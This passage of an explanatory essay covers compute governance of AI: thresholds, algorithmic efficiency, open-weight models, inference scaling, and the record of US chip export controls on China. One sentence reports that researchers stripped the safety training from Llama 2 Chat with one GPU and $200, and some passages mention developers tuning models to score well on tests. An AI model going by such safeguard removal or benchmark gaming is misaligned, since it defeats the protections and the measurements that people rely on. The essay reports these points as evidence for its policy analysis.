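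They propose five safeguards. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, control compute in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate, and review the rules at least once a year. Any controls should also include legal protections, such as court review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

These safeguards address most of d/acc supporters' concerns about abuse, but only if a government follows them, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came with no public report. The paper has a weaker response to the charge that governments exempt themselves. It notes that disclosure may be particularly sensitive for military data centres, but a government would give that same reason for an exemption.

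### Why old abilities get cheaper while leaders stay ahead

Even a trustworthy government could use chips this way only while powerful AI needs a lot of them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled how this changes. In their model, money buys a number of operations, depending on the price of hardware, and those operations produce a level of performance, depending on how good the algorithms are. They write this as

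performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which helps the largest investors too.

The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

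Suppose one company spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $10 million, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. The smaller company can reproduce the larger one's model after about 4.2 years. By then, $1 billion buys training that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the larger company is still a hundredfold ahead.

In practice the leaders' advantage in compute has tended to grow because they have increased their spending faster than others. They also keep their best methods secret, and some design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that others will reproduce them later. Overseeing the largest computing clusters should therefore help with the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

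The performance effect matters less if extra compute stops being useful. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders almost no advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues similarly that language models face diminishing returns on both training and inference compute. If so, smaller developers would gradually lose less by being behind.

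*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training with ten times the compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount, across six orders of magnitude in model size. This is an observed pattern that may not continue, and it describes technical scores, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the pattern predicted.

A small lead can also matter a lot when people compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples, and the same may be true of attackers and defenders.

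### How long until one chip is enough?

A training run of 10²⁶ operations shows how quickly the access effect might work. That was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. An H100 does at most about 990 trillion (roughly 10¹⁵) operations a second in the number format commonly used for AI. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years for the run, and 40,000 chips would need about a month. This is why training on that scale currently takes a large, conspicuous data centre.

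Now suppose the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor r each year. The run fits within one chip-year, the work one chip does in a year, after t years, where rᵗ = 3,200. Solving for t gives

t = log 3,200 ÷ log r

The answer depends heavily on r, and researchers disagree about it.

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. It uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, from December 2025, is about sixfold a year. The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. That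 estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pre-training.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years until 100 chips could do it in a year | Years until one chip could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 1.2 | 2.9 |
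| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The last column is a milestone an individual could afford. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, a chip-year costs about $16,000.

These sums leave out two things. Chips rarely run at full speed, and if they ran at only 30% of it, as Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, the wait would be about 1.1 years longer at the slowest rate and 0.3 years longer at the fastest. But chips also improve, and operations per dollar for those used in machine learning have doubled about every 2.1 years, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite. Including that would shorten the slowest wait from 7.3 to about 5.6 years for someone with a fixed budget.

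The rates are much less certain than the arithmetic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates that all put algorithmic progress at roughly three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But Epoch AI calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because they depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

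MIRI's rate is more relevant because it measures how quickly followers can match what a leader has already done. A follower can copy published methods and train on the leader's output, so catching up should be easier than moving ahead. The rate could still be too high, because newer developers may train their models to do well on the tests used for comparison, and newer models do more of their computing while answering, which a count of training compute omits.

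Epoch AI also suspects that better training data may account for most of the apparent progress in algorithms. If so, someone with one chip would also need that data, and counting chips would understate how hard the job was. Assuming that any rate will last is also risky. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier, 44-fold, which is far less than 3,200-fold.

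Buterin has guessed that it might take about five years for an ability to move from a supercomputer to a laptop. For training to fit on one data-centre chip within five years, the computing it needs would have to fall fivefold each year, which is between Ho's two estimates. A laptop is much slower than an H100. If it were a hundred times slower, the computing needed would have to fall nearly 13-fold each year, which is closer to MIRI's range. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so the guess is easier to defend if it refers to running a model. Five years is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence would also support two or ten.

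### Published weights shorten the wait

All these figures apply only if people have to train the model themselves. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to train it, and the wait then depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

Open models trail closed ones by only a few months. Epoch AI first estimated the average gap at three months, using an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. For the period since January 2026, it puts the gap at four months, or eight points on the index, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that the best open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models.

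These averages describe the strongest open models, which come from companies with large computing budgets. They show that a hobbyist can download a near-frontier model, not that a hobbyist could train one in four months. The true gap may also differ from the measured one if open-model developers work harder to score well on public tests.

Chip controls can still affect open models, because developers need many chips to train them, but the controls do little once a model is published. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one GPU and $200. A regulator that wants to influence an open model therefore has to act before its release, and would need to know about the training run in time.

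### What a compute threshold can measure

Most governments that use compute in their rules for AI developers use it as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

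Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute thresholds also spare small organisations, because reaching them is expensive. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff and experiments.

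They acknowledge that training compute is a rough measure of risk. It predicts a model's error on its training task (its loss), loss predicts the model's abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each link is imperfect. A model with few users, good safeguards and well-prepared opponents may be less dangerous than a weaker model without these advantages. They therefore want a compute threshold to determine which models regulators examine, not which safety measures developers must take. The examination would include tests of the model's abilities.

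In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) asks whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at a particular amount of compute. She concludes that thresholds, as governments have designed them, are short-sighted and likely to fail. Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in lighter rules. But she had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper arguing for licences, so she was not opposed to regulation as such.

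Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. If a threshold only triggers an examination, a harmless developer caught by mistake just has to do some paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, since nobody examines models below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Biden's order addressed this problem with a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, but that requires a government to know in advance which specialised models might be dangerous.

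The two problems can get worse at the same time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A regulator could then have far more models than its staff can examine, while efficient developers produce equally capable models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but lowering it would catch more of the models it misses. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious which way to move it.

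Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations and other ways of choosing models to examine. Heim and Koessler also recommend updating thresholds and combining them with other measures. The two sides disagree more about whether compute is a good enough starting point than about what a threshold should do.

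Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute is outdated. They made it because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and rarely more than 14%. Since then, developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after pre-training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that this has reduced the relative importance of pre-training. The EU's approach of counting all the compute that improves a model before release now looks more sensible, although that total is harder to measure.

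### From training to inference

Reinforcement learning also made models better at using extra compute while they answer. A model can now work on a question for longer, or try many answers and choose the best, so a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* discusses a simple theoretical model of this trade-off, in which halving either training or inference compute and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. If that held over a wide range, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using ten times as much compute per answer. A training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would apply only to the larger model.

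Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference could derail regulation that relies on training thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies possible controls on inference by feasibility.

The shift does not make chips less important overall. Even before it, most AI compute went to running models, known as inference. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division, both from 2021 or earlier, that inference made up 80% to 90% of AI compute. Someone who wants to run a powerful model for millions of users, or run thousands of copies of it at once, still needs a data centre or a cloud company. Cloud companies have cut off customers before, as Amazon did with the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

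Ord points out that expensive inference would also make open weights less important, because the weights are of limited use to someone who can't afford to run them well. The first human-level models might also have less impact if each copy were costly to run. But he expects inference to need fewer power-hungry data centres, and smaller sites would be harder to find. Progress in spreading training across several sites would also make the largest runs harder to detect.

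Chips might remain useful for controlling large-scale use of AI after they become less useful for controlling training. But this would require monitoring what customers do with rented computers every day, which would intrude on far more people than checking a few enormous training runs. It would also do little to stop a single user who needs only a few answers. Under such monitoring, the privacy safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose would matter much more than they did in 2024.

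### What a delay can achieve

Whether these changes defeat compute governance depends partly on what makes AI dangerous. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a model's relative ability, or how it compares with other models, from its absolute ability, or what it can do. If the greatest danger always comes from the most capable model, controls on the largest clusters will keep working for as long as the best models need those clusters. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the access effect will eventually put that ability within many people's reach.

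The same distinction limits what a pause could do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" based on compute thresholds, which it calls a pragmatic but indirect measure of risk. To address falling compute needs, it would let regulators lower the thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can without a full vote in Parliament.

A pause would stop the leading developers from advancing, but it would not by itself stop others from finding ways to reach the same level with less compute. If every large developer stopped at 10²⁶ operations and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a group with 100 chips could reach that level in about three years. At MIRI's highest rate, it would take about ten months. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about long pauses, and say that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute might not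 fully control the spread. Lowering the threshold every year would eventually extend the rules to university laboratories and then to individuals, which is the intrusive regime that Buterin and Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

Control over chips can therefore delay the most capable AI, but it cannot permanently keep an ability from everyone else. The delay might last several years, or only a few months if somebody publishes or steals the weights. Pilz and colleagues think governments should use the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or using the leaders' better models to find and fix software flaws. Sastry and colleagues similarly conclude that society should use the compute it can govern to build defences against the compute it can't. This is close to Buterin's reason for accepting some temporary restrictions.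 The case for controlling chips is thus weaker if nobody builds those defences, or if an ability favours attackers so strongly that a few more years of preparation would make little difference.

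## What have the chip export controls achieved, and what have they cost?

The case for governing AI through chips rests mostly on forecasts, but the United States has tried it at full scale. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened, loosened or rewritten its rules every year since. The results bear on two disputed claims. Supporters of compute governance think control over chips can hold back a determined rival, and d/acc supporters expect a government with that control to use it for other purposes.

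### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

Chipmakers could design around that rule because it depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-speed test with one for performance density, roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside AI processors.

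The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, would have gone much further by requiring licences worldwide. Eighteen allies would have had almost unrestricted access to American chips, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national caps. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), called it a "global rationing system" and compared it to Allied rationing in the First World War. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

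In April 2025 the same administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. It did so partly because it feared that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was becoming a serious competitor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

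| Date | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | In force, with many changes |
| October 2023 | New performance test, licensing for 43 countries | In force, with changes |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | In force |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
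| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Lifted in July 2025 |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own by half or more | Suspended from November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | US approved ten Chinese buyers in May 2026, but Chinese regulators held up the deals |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 |

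### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026 the controls mainly governed where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. Malaysia became the main place to rent them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that rented foreign chips supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

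BIS closed this route with an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, and is collecting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

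The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the training threshold in the EU's AI Act, and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. The rule would therefore cover any serious attempt to train a large model, but also many companies that only want to run one. Even the Diffusion Rule would have allowed orders more than twice this size without a licence, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

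Splitting work between sites does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds together data centres that pool their computing. Renting through a middleman does not avoid it either, because exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

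The rule also covers chips that companies have already exported. A data centre that switches existing chips to a restricted customer needs permission, and one that already serves such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chip sellers therefore have a legal reason to keep asking how buyers use their chips, and buyers who want more chips have a reason to answer.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations, but WilmerHale and the National Law Review (2026) list only the other five countries.

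The controls also aim to stop foundries from unknowingly making chips for Chinese companies. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. If the designer comes from a listed country, the foundry can generally overcome that presumption only if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. TSMC made processor dies that ended up in Huawei's best chip of 2025, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. But the rule also disrupts chip designers in Israel, who cannot use the easier "authorised" route and need individual approval.

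The legal authority for these controls is uncertain, as it was for the Fable 5 order. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power, like remote access to software, was not an export. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The House has passed the bill again, but industry groups and foreign governments object to such a broad new power over an international service, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). WilmerHale notes that the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If a court decides that BIS needed the bill, the rule's controls on renting will be at legal risk, more so than its controls on shipments. The Chip Security Act, a separate proposal in Congress, would require checks on where exported chips are.

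### How much computing power China has

The export controls have coincided with a large gap in AI chips between the United States and China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts rented and smuggled chips, puts China's share at about an eighth.

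Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That is three times what China obtained by legally importing H20s before the ban. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide 22% of China's AI computing power in 2026. If so, smuggled and rented chips together make up nearly half of China's supply, obtained through routes that the controls missed or failed to close.

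In December 2025 an American export officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones, after sending at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The United States had eight such officers worldwide in 2025. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

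Controls on the tools and parts for making chips appear to have worked better than controls on finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is still only 6%. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and has been using up a stockpile of foreign parts. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Its factories also can't buy the lithography machines needed for the densest chips. These machines are harder to smuggle than servers because they are huge and need regular servicing from ASML, while a server fits on a pallet and works anywhere with power.

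Other estimates are similar in scale. Even with assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations put the company's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. These authors favour strict controls, but Epoch AI reaches similar figures without arguing for such controls.

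Chinese developers also describe a shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company but money was not. According to a leaked transcript discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, he later told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei processors, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. The transcript may be inaccurate, and a founder seeking money has reason to stress his needs. But the four-to-one ratio is similar to the differences in Epoch AI's figures.

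### Why the models are closer than the chips

Researchers in both countries put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly six months, according to Mint, though the lead would be much larger if chips were all that mattered. In congressional testimony, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who supports tougher action against China, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

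The efficiency estimates discussed earlier show how surprising this is. Suppose China has about a seventh of America's compute, as Epoch AI's shares imply, and its developers have to wait for better methods to make up the difference. The wait is about 1.8 years if the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, and 1.1 years if it falls sixfold. It is six to nine months at the rates of 16 to 60 times a year that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found for developers catching up with a leader. The observed gap is close to the shortest of these waits.

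This could be because Chinese companies learn from the leaders, train their models to do well on tests, or put a larger share of their chips into a few important training runs. National totals don't include how many chips each developer used for its best model, so this calculation can't separate the explanations. It does suggest that a shortage of chips leads to a much shorter delay in the quality of the best models.

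Critics conclude that the controls have achieved little and may have led Chinese developers to find ways to use fewer chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese companies then released in open models. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, also reports that restricted Chinese companies have responded by innovating. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the controls with those of the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it.

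Defenders can answer that without the controls, the six-month gap might not exist, or China might be ahead. Compute also determines how many people can use a model, how many copies can run at once and how many experiments researchers can try. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to get worse because its demand for compute is growing quickly, and warns that selling China H200s could erode the American advantage. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, told reporters that even half-hearted enforcement of the November rule would be "a pretty big shift".

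Nobody can settle what effect the controls have had without knowing what would have happened without them. Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have matched American purchases even in an open market. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first rule. Kyle Chan, who testified at the same hearing as Mahmood, attributes China's focus on efficiency and practical uses to both scarcity and Beijing's priorities.

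Companies stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, smugglers and rental firms supplied others, and the US government repeatedly changed which chips could be sold. The record therefore shows the effects of leaky controls. It helps predict how a government would apply such controls, but not what perfect enforcement could do. The November rule may provide better evidence. If it works, rented computing should shrink and the gap between models should widen during 2027. If data centres in Malaysia respond by sending their chips to China, as some in the industry expect, smuggling should rise instead.

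### Did the controls spread?

The controls began with goods going to China and grew to cover shipments to 43 countries, memory chips, rented computing anywhere and the ownership of a foreign data centre's customers. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

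The controls grew because each rule left a gap that companies then used. Banning chip sales to China made it profitable to sell through Singapore, and banning shipments made it profitable to rent the chips out. An honest official trying to make the original rule work would have proposed many of the same extensions, but the d/acc objection does not depend on bad faith. If a chokepoint works only when officials keep extending it to new countries and customers, that intrusion is one of its drawbacks.

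Expansion wasn't inevitable either. The largest extension, the Diffusion Rule, never took practical effect, and BIS has now withdrawn its country caps and its controls on model weights. The new rule is narrower: it adds five destinations rather than covering the whole world, its limit applies only to companies from listed countries, and it exempts computing used solely to recommend products or content. But BIS gave itself the power to add countries and to notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence. In June it used the same kind of letter to impose a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

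Foreign companies bear most of the burden. The Malaysian arm of the Dubai company Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect. Investors have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, many built for Chinese tenants. Some operators expected the change and wrote contracts that let them drop Chinese customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. American companies therefore stand to rent the capacity that Chinese ones lose, perhaps at a discount.

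The controls have also reduced American companies' sales and added compliance costs. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the ban. Nvidia would benefit from looser rules, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the best-known opponents of strict ones. His return to the company in November at President Trump's urging may affect how strictly officials enforce the new rule. If the industry captures chip policy, it will more likely weaken the controls than use them to exclude rivals.

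### Were they traded?

Washington has used the controls to bargain with China. The Affiliates Rule would have automatically extended restrictions to many Chinese subsidiaries. The government suspended it six weeks after publication, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in South Korea. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China's pause on some of its own rare earth export controls ends the same day.

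The clearest evidence for the accusation of abuse is that the government also sought money from the sales. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and when he announced the H200 decision in December he said the government would take 25%. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, so it can't make a dangerous sale safe. If a sale was already safe, the government was charging for permission it had no security reason to withhold.

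A defender could reply that bargaining over security measures is ordinary diplomacy, and that China gave up something valuable in return. Washington also kept the central controls on the best chips. BIS announced the November rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which counts against the idea that everything was negotiable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes more modestly that the H200 licences and the plans for remote access sent "mixed signals" about what Washington wants.

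Domestic politics probably influenced the timing. Huang had just resigned over a scandal involving a former executive of a Singapore company under scrutiny for suspected chip smuggling, and the Republicans had lost the midterm elections. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Agencies don't usually admit this, and WilmerHale takes it as evidence of a split inside the government. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, blamed domestic pressure and departmental power struggles. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in that reading, but the American evidence partly supports it. The rule could still be a good one despite its political origins, but companies and allies will find it harder to predict the next one.

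### Substitutes and retaliation

The controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to switch suppliers. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, although the comparison uses chips' rated speeds, not their performance in practice. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

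Beijing has also limited China's supply of American chips. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had lifted its ban. According to Forkast, American officials later approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but the deals stalled awaiting approval in China. China therefore seems willing to accept fewer chips now to build up its own industry. That weakens the argument for selling China American chips to keep it dependent, because its government can refuse them. It also weakens the claim that American controls alone created Huawei's market.

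So far Huawei's gains are large within China but small in the world. Its sales reflect how little Nvidia can sell in China more than how good Huawei's chips are. It is unclear whether these guaranteed sales will pay for the research that eventually replaces ASML and the foreign memory makers. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce the most advanced kind of lithography machine until after 2030. If China does produce it, the United States will have lost one of its most effective chokepoints, and it will be impossible to say how much sooner that happened because of the controls.

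China has already retaliated effectively. In December 2024 it responded to wider chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The newspaper also reports that China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China suspended the minerals ban as part of the truce and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

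This follows from Farrell and Newman's theory, though in their main cases only one side controls a hub. When each side holds a chokepoint that the other needs, each can limit how far the other goes. China threatened countermeasures over the November rule but had taken none by 24 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its commerce ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience", according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. American control of chips is less secure than TSMC's and Nvidia's market shares suggest, because it depends partly on minerals whose supply another government can stop.

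### Rivalry and safety

None of this shows whether the controls make AI safer, because safety was not their main purpose. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's access to chips critical for military advantage. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry. Achieving those aims would help the United States compete with China, but it would reduce the risk of a dangerous AI system only if other conditions also held.

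Defenders of the controls can make a reasonable safety case. The world is safer if a government that would use advanced AI for cyberattacks, weapons or surveillance does not have it, regardless of who else does. A large lead would also give American developers extra months to test their models, and regulators would have fewer developers to check.

But the controls don't require anyone to use the lead that way. They put no safety conditions on American developers, who received 72% of the world's compute and can now expect to rent some of the chips that Chinese companies must give up. Moving chips from a data centre's Chinese tenants to its American ones leaves the total number of chips unchanged and probably speeds up the leader. Half a year is also little time to solve a hard technical problem, and a rival that close behind gives the leader a good reason to keep going.

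Controls can also push development into forms that are harder to supervise. Chinese companies have responded to scarcity partly by publishing efficient open models, which anyone can run and which can't be recalled after release. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that because open models need less computing power to use, China can spread AI through its factories and collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. The commission advises Congress and is critical of Beijing, so its doubt about how much the controls can achieve deserves attention. Its concern is industrial competition, but people who would misuse these models can get them too.

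A chip rule written for safety would apply to large training runs wherever they took place and whoever owned the company, and it would make access depend on testing and security rather than on the location of a head office. The November rule bases access on head office location, so a careless American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford, while even a careful Chinese developer needs a licence it may not get. Buterin objects to export controls for this reason, that they restrict one side and trust the other. The Diffusion Rule came a little closer to a safety rule because it tied some privileges to secure data centres and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it also ranked countries by how much Washington trusted them.

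The controls may also make it harder for the United States and China to agree on a common rule. American and Chinese officials planned to hold their first dialogue on AI safety around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the dispute over chips might affect it. Any treaty limiting large training runs would require each government to let the other verify what its data centres were doing. After four years of controls, China has reason to suspect that an American proposal to inspect chips is meant to keep it behind. But without the controls, the United States might have had less to offer China in such a negotiation, because easing them is one of the few things Beijing wants that Washington can grant quickly.

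## Is it more dangerous to concentrate powerful AI or to spread it?

American export controls make sense as a safety measure only if powerful AI is safer in fewer hands. People who mainly fear terrorists and reckless developers tend to think it is, while those more worried about dictators tend to disagree. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a middle course by giving their best hacking models only to users they had approved.

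### The case for restriction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (mainly beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that almost certainly devastates the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

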